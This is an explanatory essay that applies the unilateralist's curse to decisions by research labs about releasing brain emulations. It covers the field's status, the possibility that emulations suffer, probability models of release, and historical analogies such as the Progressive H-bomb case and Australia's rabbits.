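# The unilateralist's curse and the release of brain emulations

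## Brain emulations and what it means to release one

A brain emulation is a computer model that aims to reproduce a brain's components and internal causal dynamics as well as its outward behaviour. Nobody has yet built one that meets the stricter definitions, even of a worm, but neuroscientists now have enough data on small animals that the first could plausibly be built within years. A lab that succeeds will have to decide whether to release its emulation, which means making it available in a form that outsiders can copy and run without the lab's permission.

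If several labs hold an emulation, any of them can release it whatever the others think. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described such situations in general terms and named their main hazard the unilateralist's curse. The group acts too often because the member with the highest estimate of the action's value decides for everyone. The application to emulations is largely an inference from their general argument.

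### Copying behaviour and copying causes

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) sharply distinguishes simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation matches the outputs of its target, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent an answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

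Nobody knows how detailed the "chosen level" must be for a faithful model, including whether it needs glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones or individual proteins. The survey treats this as a matter for experiment. Its accompanying website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), nevertheless sets a minimum of approximately all the neurons, an accurate wiring map down to single synapses (the junctions between neurons), a diversity of cell types, and activity computed at the timescale on which neurons fire. The threshold for a "whole brain" has also risen, from 90% of neurons in the survey to 95% on the website. In the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons, the survey's project lead, adds requirements, including hormones and the rewiring that comes with learning, and finds that no existing model has all the necessary parts.

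Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that a model meets any of these standards. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026), Bingni Brunton and two colleagues joined a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The hybrid walked like a real fly, but they describe it as biologically meaningless.

Building an emulation takes three capabilities. Researchers must first record activity in a living brain, using electrodes or fluorescent proteins that light up when neurons fire. They must then map the wiring, which destroys the brain. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its errors by hand. Finally, researchers must model the brain on a computer. The wiring shows which neurons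 connect, but researchers need the recordings to find out how those neurons behave. They represent each neuron as an equation with adjustable parameters and tune these until the network reproduces the recorded activity. They then test the model on recordings they held back and inside a simulated body.

### Where the field stands in late 2026

The three capabilities have advanced unevenly. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, except for the fly's wiring, where *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports a newer result.

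| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten individuals | about half | basic movement and sensing |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | brain and nerve cord, both sexes | tens of thousands | whole-brain model of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | about one million | single brain regions |
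| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre, largely uncorrected | tiny samples from patients | all neurons, with guessed wiring |

The worm *C. elegans* shows that a small nervous system can still be hard to emulate. Its wiring has been public since 1986, but its body twists and swings so fast that no algorithm can track all its neurons as it crawls. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* adds that the existing recordings, wiring maps and molecular data are hard to combine because they come from different worms.

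In 2024, a Berkeley group published a model of the fly brain that used its complete wiring. When the researchers stimulated the model's taste neurons, activity spread in patterns that reasonably matched recordings from real flies. Schons notes that they had silenced most of the virtual brain to get this result, and that the model neither flew nor learned. The human entry in the table should be discounted even more. Researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show a single cell.

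Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. Schons doubts that AI will shorten these timelines much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) think that AI could bring emulations sooner than current progress suggests. They also see an advantage in considering the ethics early, while nobody yet has an incentive to discount an emulation's interests.

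Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that the total is probably no more than 5,000 if related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. The first holders, meaning labs or people able to release an emulation, would therefore probably be few. Their number could grow as costs fall. Schons expects a first mouse wiring map to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each later one in the tens of millions.

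### Four things a lab might publish

Labs in this field publish often, but most of what they publish is not an emulation. What an outsider can do with it depends on how much work remains to build one.

Readers of a paper learn that something is possible and roughly how to do it, but they need microscopes, animals and money to repeat the work. Schons estimates that emulating a brain with under a million neurons takes an investment of around $100 million.

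A published wiring map, or connectome, spares its users the work of slicing and tracing a brain. Anyone can download the map of the male fly's nervous system that Januszewski and Jain describe, with its 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and within two weeks of its release hobbyists were hooking it up to video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains why these were not uploaded flies. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell. Whoever wants to run it has to guess those values or fit them to other data. That gap may narrow, since one of the main aims Zanichelli and colleagues set for the field is a method for inferring how neurons behave from their structure and molecular make-up. If that succeeds, a detailed map would provide most of what an emulation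 needs, and other people could use a map that is harmless to publish today to build one ten years later.

Model code is the software that computes the neurons' equations. Bradley and Saad list NEST and OpenWorm among the open packages that already exist. An outsider can do little with code alone, because the data needed to set the parameters is scarce. According to Schons, a 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as a worm has, but there is still no good model of the worm.

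A complete runnable emulation combines the code, the wiring and the fitted parameters, perhaps with a simulated body. An outsider could start, pause, copy, alter or delete it without collecting any data or knowing much neuroscience. Only publishing this package counts as release. A lab that lets visiting scientists run experiments on its own machines has not released the emulation, because it can still refuse them access or withdraw it.

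Hardware would limit who could use a released emulation, at least at first. By Schons's estimates, a gaming computer can run a network the size of a fly's brain, so any enthusiast could run a released fly emulation. The simplest possible model of a mouse brain needs about 20 graphics processors, and a human one needs 20,000. Only organisations with a large data centre could initially run a released human emulation, but the files would remain in circulation as computing became cheaper.

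### Why well-meaning labs would disagree

Even if every lab with an emulation wanted only to do good, the labs' estimates of the value of release could differ widely, because the possible harms and benefits are both large and several of them depend on questions that nobody can yet answer.

Copying an emulation multiplies the other effects of releasing it. Bradley and Saad point out that emulations would take vastly more computation to develop than to run, so their makers could mass-produce them soon after finishing the first. Once an emulation is publicly available, its makers no longer decide how many copies exist.

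Each copy would also be at the mercy of whoever ran it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts from Sandberg's point that anybody with access to the host computer could erase or change an emulation's mental states, or copy it undetected. Chomanski then imagines a genie who offers to bring a frozen embryo to life if the child carries an implant that lets one man, Balthasar, alter its moods and intelligence or kill it. Balthasar is morally permitted to accept in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. In the actual world, whether he may accept depends on what restrains him. Chomanski considers licences for makers, monitoring, and punishment for abuse, but doubts that any single authority would administer them well. Release would weaken all of these safeguards, because an authority cannot license or inspect people it does not know about.

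Mistreatment matters most if the emulation can suffer. Chomanski recounts warnings from several philosophers, including Thomas Metzinger, that researchers could accidentally create suffering on an enormous scale and fail to notice. For emulated animals, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy in *Ethics of brain emulations*. According to the bioethics site BioEdge, the principle is that people should presume an emulation may feel and think whatever its original could, and should treat it as they would treat the original. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* includes Sandberg's example that, under this rule, pinching an emulated mouse's tail is as cruel as pinching a real mouse's tail.

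*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* describes emulations as a way to study how neurological diseases arise and how cognition forms, with experimental control that living brains do not allow. Live Science reports that some people hope virtual animals could replace live ones in the laboratory. A lab that cares about animal suffering could therefore see emulating a mouse as harmful if it thinks the emulation feels anything, or as sparing a live mouse if it thinks the emulation feels nothing.

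Release would also allow outside checks. A lab that keeps its emulation private is the only judge of whether the emulation is faithful and how well it is treated. Outsiders with a copy could look for signs of distress that the lab had missed or had reasons to overlook.

Release also affects who controls an emulation. Chomanski argues that competing institutions would protect emulations better than a monopoly, because a being is less vulnerable when more independent parties can supply what it needs. This argument only partly supports release, because Chomanski's human-like emulations can earn money and switch to another protector, while a copy on a stranger's computer cannot leave. For animal emulations, which could not bargain, Chomanski suggests letting third parties sue on their behalf, but someone would again have to find the emulations first.

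*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) made an early argument for openness that depends on computer security. It argued that open technology makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured the first view, along with open science and open-source code. Their recommendation concerns methods and software, so it does not settle whether to release a finished emulation. But it shows how two labs with identical values could disagree about openness because they forecast computer security differently.

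There is also disagreement about whether the research should happen at all. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that working towards human emulations is likely to do great harm, even though a finished emulation would be an AI with mostly human values. Zanichelli and colleagues, by contrast, report a hope that brain-like AI might be easier to align with human values. Schons began with a similar hope but has become less certain of it.

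Uncertainty about consciousness widens the range of estimates more than any of these questions. Functionalists hold that what matters for a mind is the pattern of cause and effect in the brain. If they are right, a faithful emulation should have the experiences of the original. Chomanski also cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness may depend on the specific hardware of neurons, including the interaction between their electrical and chemical signals. In that case, a model of the brain's wiring and firing might not be conscious at all. Observing the emulation will not settle the question, because a faithful emulation of a person would complain of pain just as the person would, and both views can explain that.

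Whether release seems worthwhile can depend heavily on the probability *p* that the emulation can suffer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits of release are worth 1 unit and the harm is 100 units if the emulation can suffer and zero otherwise. The expected value of release is then 1 − 100*p*. A lab that puts *p* at 0.1% gets +0.9 and favours release, while a lab that puts it at 20% gets −19 and strongly opposes it. A thoughtful person could hold either probability. The figure of 100 is also uncertain, because the harm grows with the number of copies and with how badly people treat them, and the lab controls neither after release.

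Suppose five labs hold the same emulation, and releasing it would do harm, worth −10 on some common scale. Each lab honestly estimates the value of release but makes its own errors, and the estimates are −25, −18, −11, −4 and +8. Four labs keep the emulation private, and the fifth puts it online, believing this will do good. The average estimate is exactly right at −10, so the labs would not have released the emulation if they had acted on the average. Because any lab could act alone, the outcome depended on the most optimistic estimate, and the other four labs cannot recall the copies.

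## Why release becomes likely when any one lab can do it

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a simple model in which an outcome like that of the five labs is more likely than not, even though every member of the group is honest and wants to do good. The paper's examples range from a surprise birthday party to geoengineering. Applying the model to brain emulations requires little more than replacing its "agents" with labs.

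### From one lab's error to release

Suppose that N labs hold the same emulation and that releasing it has a true value, V∗, which is the same whichever lab acts. V∗ is positive if release would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), in an earlier version of the argument, assumes that the common good depends partly on the wellbeing of all morally significant individuals. If an emulation can suffer, its suffering would therefore count towards V∗.

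No lab knows V∗, so each relies on an estimate, which equals V∗ plus a random error d. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. Each lab releases the emulation if its own estimate is positive and keeps it private otherwise.

Now let V∗ be negative, so that release would do harm. A lab releases by mistake only if its error is large enough to lift its estimate above zero, which means that d must exceed −V∗. The probability of this is 1 − F(−V∗), and the probability that the lab correctly holds back is F(−V∗). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N labs hold back is F(−V∗) multiplied by itself N times. Release happens unless every lab holds back, so:

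P(release) = 1 − F(−V∗)^N

In their numerical example, Bostrom and colleagues use normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Value is therefore measured in units of a lab's typical error, and V∗ = −1 describes a release whose harm is as large as that error. A single lab would misjudge this release as beneficial 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one lab makes this mistake grows quickly as more labs become able to act.

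| Labs able to release | Chance that at least one does | Average number judging release harmful | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.8 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.7 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 50% | 3.4 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 58% | 4.2 | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 8.4 | +0.54 |
| 20 | 97% | 16.8 | +0.87 |

With five labs, about four on average judge release harmful, yet at least one lab releases the emulation 58% of the time. In roughly two thirds of those cases, a single lab releases it while the other four would have kept it private. Each additional lab judges as well as the first, with estimates still centred on −1, but the highest estimate tends to rise as labs are added.

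The chance of release depends on the size of the harm relative to the spread of the labs' errors. If the harm stays the same, the five-lab figure rises from 58% to 84% when the spread doubles and falls to 11% when it halves. In the earlier example, the harm was 10 and the errors had a standard deviation of about 11, which gives a 65% chance of release.

A lab could still release an emulation when the harm would be terrible, because the labs' errors could grow along with the stakes. If the errors stay small, so that the harm is three times the typical error, the chance that any of five labs releases is less than 1%. But if release might lead to millions of suffering copies, a lab that wrongly dismisses the possibility of suffering makes a correspondingly larger error. If the harm and the errors both grow a hundredfold, the chance of release stays the same.

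Some labs may simply ask whether release would do good, without estimating how much. Suppose ten labs answer independently, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the correct answer is no. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. There is therefore about a 65% chance that at least one lab releases the emulation, even though on average nine of the ten judge correctly.

Bostrom and colleagues prove in the 2013 paper that the risk of someone acting mistakenly approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it. In that case, nobody ever makes a big enough mistake. Such a maximum is hard to identify for emulations while people disagree about whether they can suffer. But labs that rely on the same evidence will share some of their errors, so the risk will grow more slowly with the number of labs.

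### What happens when release is a good idea

The effect is lopsided, in that having several labs protects very well against excessive caution. If release would do one unit of good, a single lab would wrongly hold back 15.9% of the time. With five labs, the public would miss out only if all five made that mistake, which happens in about one in 10,000 cases.

Additional labs make both good and bad releases more likely, so whether they help depends on how often release would do good. Suppose release is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. A lab with perfect knowledge would achieve 0.5 on average, because it would release only in the good cases. One lab with imperfect knowledge achieves 0.34. Two such labs, each acting on its own estimate, also achieve 0.34, because the second lab adds as many bad releases as good ones. The average falls to 0.21 with five labs and 0.09 with ten. With very many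 labs it approaches zero, because at least one lab releases the emulation in nearly every case and the good and bad outcomes cancel out.

The same labs would do much better if most possible releases were beneficial. The model gives us a reason to expect that too many harmful releases will happen, but not a reason to think that releasing emulations is usually harmful.

### Unselfish labs with unbiased estimates

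Every lab in the model cares only about the common good, but the labs disagree about what would serve it, and that disagreement alone is enough to cause harmful releases. Selfish motives would add to the risk. Suppose each lab also expects fame or funding that it values at half a unit. It will then release even when it thinks doing so would cause up to half a unit of harm. The chance that at least one of five labs releases an emulation with a true value of −1 rises from 58% without selfish motives to 84% with them.

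The labs' estimates are also unbiased in the model, meaning each lab is as likely to guess too low as too high. If every lab were too optimistic, even a lab with no rivals might release an emulation that it should have kept private. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is a separate problem from the curse.

A general tendency towards pessimism would reduce the risk but not remove it. Suppose every lab's estimates run one unit too low, so that they centre on −2 when the truth is −1. Each lab then has a 2.3% chance of releasing by mistake, and the chance that at least one of five labs does so is 11%. The risk still passes 50% at 31 holders. That would be a lot of labs for such a small field, but employees who can copy the files also count as holders, so a few labs could reach that number.

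The labs' one serious failing is that they take their own estimates at face value. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the result depends on this assumption. A lab that considered why the others were holding back would have a reason to doubt its own favorable estimate, and would release less often. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point, though they doubt that real people can usually do the necessary calculation.

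### The winner's curse

The unilateralist's curse takes its name and basic structure from auctions. In the 1950s and 1960s, oil companies bid for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, and engineers at Atlantic Richfield noticed that the sites their company won usually held less oil than it had expected. According to Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, the engineers' explanation was that the company won where its geologists had been particularly optimistic, so the winning bids were not a random sample of all its bids. The engineers called this the winner's curse.

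The winner's curse can occur even when bidders underestimate the prize on average. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8, and over 48 auctions the students' average estimate was only $5.13. The average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. Although most students guessed too low, the jar still went to someone who had guessed too high. Similarly, 31 overcautious holders of an emulation would probably include one who released it.

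Competition makes the problem worse if bidders respond to more rivals by bidding more aggressively, when they should become more cautious. Bidders made this mistake in experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, which Thaler also describes. Those in small groups usually made a profit, while those in groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction.

The evidence from real oil leases is more mixed. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. A second analysis, using different assumptions about prices and interest rates, concluded that the companies would have made money overall, but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. The second result fits Thaler's milder form of the winner's curse, in which the winner makes a profit, but less than it expected.

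Bostrom and colleagues see the participants' goals as the main difference between the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse. A bidder wants to gain from the purchase, while a lab in their model wants everyone to gain from the release. With emulations, the two cases also differ in who finds out about the mistake. An oil company pays for its own dry well and can adjust its next bid. If a lab releases an emulation that can suffer, the copies suffer much of the harm, and the lab may never learn what strangers do with them. Labs would therefore have fewer chances than oil companies to discover that they had been too optimistic.

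### Why the wisdom of crowds does not help

Adding labs makes the release decision worse, even though larger groups often make better decisions than smaller ones. The classic argument for large groups is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

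The labs in the model meet these conditions. If the five labs had followed the majority, they would have wrongly released the emulation about 3% of the time instead of 58%. With ten labs that are each right 90% of the time, a majority would be wrong in about one case in 7,000, while the chance that at least one lab is wrong is 65%. The labs have the same information in both cases, so the difference comes from whether a majority or a single lab can decide.

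Bostrom and colleagues call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of the jury theorem. They describe the theorem as a claim about a group's average estimate, which is a little loose because the theorem concerns majority votes, but averages behave similarly. When V∗ = −1, the average of five independent estimates would wrongly favour release only about 1% of the time. As the group grows, the average becomes more accurate, while the highest estimate moves further from the truth.

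### Actions that someone can undo or block

A mistake does the most damage when nobody can reverse it, as with a released emulation. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the curse also affects reversible actions, in a milder form. Undoing a mistake takes resources, the harm may occur before anyone notices, and people who disagree may keep reversing one another's decisions.

Suppose each of five labs is considering whether to let paying customers experiment on its emulation over the internet instead of releasing it. The most optimistic lab is again likely to go first. It can close the service if the other labs persuade it that the emulation is suffering, but by then the emulation may have suffered for months. If the signs of distress are subtle, the lab may see no reason to close the service.

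A lab that keeps an emulation private can easily change its mind the next year, which adds to the risk of release. If each lab's second estimate were completely independent of its first, two rounds of decisions by five labs would be as risky as one round by ten, and the chance of release would rise from 58% to 82%. Real labs would carry over many of their earlier beliefs, so the increase would be smaller. Still, one decision to release is enough, however many times a lab has decided against it.

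The opposite problem, called spoiling, arises when an action needs everyone's agreement, because any one party can then block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, whom the ruler of the underworld promised to free if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he was not freed. The mathematics is the same as for the curse, with the sign reversed. If five labs could release an emulation only if all agreed, and release would do one unit of good, at least one lab would block it 58% of the time. Giving every lab a veto would therefore replace a bias towards release with an equally strong bias against it.

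### A bomb article and thirteen rabbits

In two of the paper's historical examples, any of several people could have acted at any time, and eventually one did. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, prepared to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Bostrom and colleagues say that only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and that each had chosen not to reveal it. The government tried to stop publication in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, and the judge in that case put the number of countries with the bomb at five (Warren, 1979).

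The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told the court that the article would greatly benefit the United States by showing that its security depended on open debate. Warren thought the article could help other countries build the bomb and barred the magazine from publishing the technical details. But he also wrote that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the matter. The model requires only this kind of disagreement among well-meaning people.

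The ban achieved little because it stopped only one holder of the secret, and there were more holders than the government had counted. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at a national laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret, and seven newspapers printed their letter. Another newspaper article included a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that disclosed the secret directly. The government gave up, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

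The case fits the model imperfectly. Governments had military reasons for keeping the secret, whatever they thought about the common good, and the newspapers were reacting to the ban rather than judging the question independently. Bostrom and colleagues also think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits, and in 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin did so, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". According to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*, he released 13 on his estate on Christmas Day, and at least 150 million feral rabbits now live in the country. One person's optimism was enough to cause damage that fell mostly on others and that nobody has managed to undo. The first rabbits mattered less than their descendants, just as the first copies of a released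 emulation would matter less than later ones.

However, it is not clear that Austin's neighbours held back because they foresaw the danger. Technology Networks' *DNA Solves Australian Rabbit Plague Puzzle* reports that people brought rabbits to Australia at least 90 times between 1788 and 1859 without starting an invasion. A genetic study has since traced the plague to Austin's estate. The review *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* contrasts the domestic breeds that settlers kept from the beginning with the wild rabbits that arrived in 1859, which suggests that the type of rabbit made a difference. Austin therefore had decades of seemingly reassuring experience to draw on, but the earlier rabbits may have been less invasive than his. A lab could make a similar mistake by releasing a mouse emulation because earlier releases of worm and fly emulations had seemed harmless.

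## Checking whether a release decision is exposed to the curse

A lab that has finished an emulation and is inclined to release it needs to know whether it is in the same position as the five labs in the model. If nobody else could release, or if everyone agrees about the effects, the lab can weigh benefits against harms as it would in any other decision under uncertainty.

The closest published application of the argument is *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay by the Oxford philosopher Bradford Saad about organisations that campaign on behalf of digital minds. These are AI systems that merit moral consideration for their own sake, and Saad's *Introduction to Meditations on Digital Minds* counts brain simulations among AI systems. In the essay's main example, ten such organisations consider whether to make the topic a national political issue. Nine correctly conclude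 that it would be better to wait, but the tenth goes ahead.

On Saad's account, the curse is a risk when several parties share goals, more than one of them can act regardless of what the others do, and the act would significantly affect those goals. Their judgements must also be fallible and independent, and each party must act on its own. These conditions need to hold only roughly. Saad adds that freedom to act alone can be good when the downsides are minor and easily reversed, or when they fall on whoever acts while everyone gets the benefits, though reversibility is not one of the listed conditions. Saad does not discuss releasing emulations, so the conditions need some adapting before a lab can use them as checks.

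### What a lab should ask

A lab can test for shared goals by asking what evidence would change each party's mind. If one lab wants to release a mouse emulation because it thinks the emulation feels nothing, but would keep it private if convinced otherwise, it shares a goal with a lab that already believes the emulation can feel. A lab that would release it either way has a different goal. Moral disagreement is harder to classify, as when two labs agree that the mouse can suffer but differ over how much its suffering counts. The model still fits if each lab accepts that its moral view could be wrong, because a moral mistake then works like any other error in the estimate.

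The lab should then ask whether anyone else could put the emulation online tomorrow without the lab's help. A contract or a law against release lowers the chance that another party acts, perhaps by a lot, but a party that has the files could still release them.

Labs are more fallible on some questions than on others. They will mostly agree about whether an emulated brain reproduces real recordings, but they may disagree widely about whether it suffers. A lab can roughly estimate the spread of opinion by asking a few of its own scientists to write down, separately and before any discussion, how much good or harm release would do. If some expect good and others expect harm, other labs are probably divided too. If they all agree, either the question is easy or they are all missing the same thing.

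The lab must also work out how much of the harm would fall on others. If the emulation can suffer, most of it would fall on the copies. The size of the effect also differs enormously between a worm emulation and a human one.

Finally, could the lab get every copy back within a week? It could close an online service that quickly, but could not recall a fly emulation from enthusiasts' computers. The answer is less obvious for a human emulation. Only a few organisations could run it at first, and the lab might persuade them to stop, but other people would still have the files.

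If no other party can act, or if nobody could be wrong, there is no curse. If the effects are small or easy to undo, the curse may operate but does little harm, and a lab might reasonably ignore it. If the parties want different things, release can still do great harm, but the labs must resolve a conflict of interest as well as a difference of opinion.

### Counting the holders

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so a chain reaction, and a bomb, might be possible. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he correctly guessed that other scientists were doing similar experiments and could release the same information. Rotblat at first resolved to tell nobody, and others may well have done the same. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded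 that he had overestimated the German threat.

An emulation lab has to make the same kind of guess about people it cannot see. The easiest holders to count are the organisations with a copy of the files, though one project can include several. For instance, the Janelia research campus, the University of Cambridge, a British government-funded laboratory and Google jointly mapped the male fruit fly's nervous system, according to HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). If an emulation came from a similar collaboration, each partner with a full copy would be a holder.

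Employees who can copy the files are also holders. Even if a lab's management decides against release, a leak depends on the person with access who is most optimistic about releasing the files. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about journalists, saying that sensitive information is more likely to come out when more of them have it.

The lab should consider intruders separately, because somebody who steals an emulation may want money or notoriety, or may keep it unpublished. The lab should include thieves when estimating the chance of release, but it cannot assume that they have weighed the common good or would respond to an argument about it.

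The last group, teams that could rebuild the emulation from public data, is the hardest to identify. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a person can act alone on a gene drive, which spreads an altered gene through a wild population, either by releasing the altered organism or by publishing how to make it. Similarly, a lab that keeps its emulation private but publishes the wiring map, the recordings and the fitting method has done much of the work other teams would need to do to rebuild it.

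To see how much the extra groups matter, take three labs with the same emulation, a release worth −1, and the 15.9% chance of misjudgement that each lab has in the model. If the labs were the only holders, the chance of release would be 40%. Now add some invented figures:

- Each lab has 20 employees who can copy the files, and each employee has a 1% chance of leaking them.
- Each lab has a 5% chance of a break-in that ends with the files online.
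- Two outside teams could rebuild the emulation, and they judge as well as the labs do.

If everyone acts independently, the chance that nobody releases is the product of the chances that each group holds back. Those chances are 0.60 for the labs, 0.55 for the staff, 0.86 for the intruders and 0.71 for the outside teams, and their product is about 0.20. The chance of release is therefore about 80%, as high as it would be with nine or ten labs and no other holders.

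A lab's own count of the others who could release an emulation will usually be too low. Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 version that the participants may not know of each other's existence. A lab that has an emulation but thinks releasing it would be harmful also has little reason to announce that it has one. The quiet holders are therefore likely to be the ones who oppose release, so a lab that looks only at its visible rivals will underestimate the opposition to release as well as the number of holders.

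The count also goes out of date, because costs fall and each published dataset makes the next team's job easier. A lab that correctly believes it is alone this year may no longer be alone in three years, even if no other team has announced anything.

Undercounting the holders matters most when there are few of them. A lab that thinks it is the only holder, but has overlooked one other, puts the chance of a harmful release at 16% when it is 29%. A lab that counts ten holders and has overlooked an eleventh underestimates the chance by only about three percentage points. So a lab that believes it is the only holder has the strongest reason to check for others.

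### When labs share their mistakes

The 58% figure for five labs depends on their errors being independent, which they would not be. The labs would read the same papers, probably fit their models to some of the same recordings, and perhaps rely on the same theory of consciousness. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in the 2013 version that real agents are likely to have overlapping information, and that including it would make the model far more complex. But a simple version that includes it is easy to calculate.

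Suppose each lab's error has two parts, one that all five labs share and one that is its own. A correlation of 0.5 means the shared part accounts for half the variance. The table shows how often a release worth −1 would go ahead if any lab could act alone, and how often it would if the labs averaged their estimates and acted on the average.

| Correlation between the labs' errors | At least one of five labs releases | The average favours release |
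|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 15% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the five labs are about as dangerous as three independent ones. A higher correlation weakens the curse (middle column), but it also makes pooling less effective (right-hand column), because averaging removes the errors that differ between labs and leaves the error they share. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of labs that pooled their estimates would wrongly favour release about 8% of the time.

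The curse is the gap between the two columns, and the gap disappears when all the labs make the same mistake. Suppose every lab accepts a false theory that only living cells can feel anything. They would all judge release harmless, so none would be an outlier. A lab whose rivals all agreed with it would have escaped the curse but would be no more likely to be right. To catch a shared mistake, it would need evidence that not all the labs had used, or critics who reject the theory.

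### Careless, bold and self-interested labs

The labs in the model are equally good at judging release. Saad points out that real actors vary, and that the more error-prone ones will take harmful unilateral actions more often. Suppose four labs make errors half the usual size, while a fifth makes errors twice the usual size. Each of the four would wrongly release an emulation worth −1 only 2.3% of the time, but the fifth would do so 31% of the time. The chance that at least one lab releases it is 37%, and when that happens, the fifth lab is among the labs that release it about five times out of six.

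Saad adds that an actor who judges badly is also likely to carry out the action badly. The original model does not allow for this, because it assumes that the act has the same value whoever performs it. That assumption can fail even for digital files, because labs with the same emulated mouse might release different packages. One might include tests for signs of distress and instructions for running the mouse in a tolerable environment, while another might upload the raw files with half the parameters badly fitted. If the second lab is also more likely to release, the average release will be worse than the average version across all the labs.

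Tolerance for risk has a similar effect. Imagine two equally intelligent and well-meaning labs whose estimates are equally accurate. One releases whenever its estimate is above zero, and the other releases only when its estimate is above one, because a release cannot be undone. If the release is actually worth −1, the first lab goes ahead seven times as often as the second.

Saad also warns that people's fondness for their own ideas leads them to overrate those ideas and overlook their flaws. A lab that has spent ten years and a hundred million dollars on an emulation would have trouble judging it impartially. Unlike the random errors in the model, this bias pushes most labs in the same direction, towards overestimating the value of releasing their work.

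A release made for profit is different because it may not involve a mistake. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways in which self-interested agents can act against the common good. What benefits the agent may harm everyone else, or the agent may overestimate its own benefit. The second is a mistake that resembles the winner's curse, and better information could correct it. In the first case, a company that expects to earn a great deal by releasing an emulation, and does not much mind what happens to the copies, would learn nothing it cared about from the other labs' estimates.

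Rivalry can lead even a lab that cares about the harm to release an emulation. Suppose a lab thinks release would be harmful but expects a competitor to release a similar emulation next month. It may reason that the harm will happen anyway, so it might as well take the credit. If the competitor is thinking the same way, both may release emulations that neither wanted online. They agree about the facts, and each would have held back if it had trusted the other to do so.

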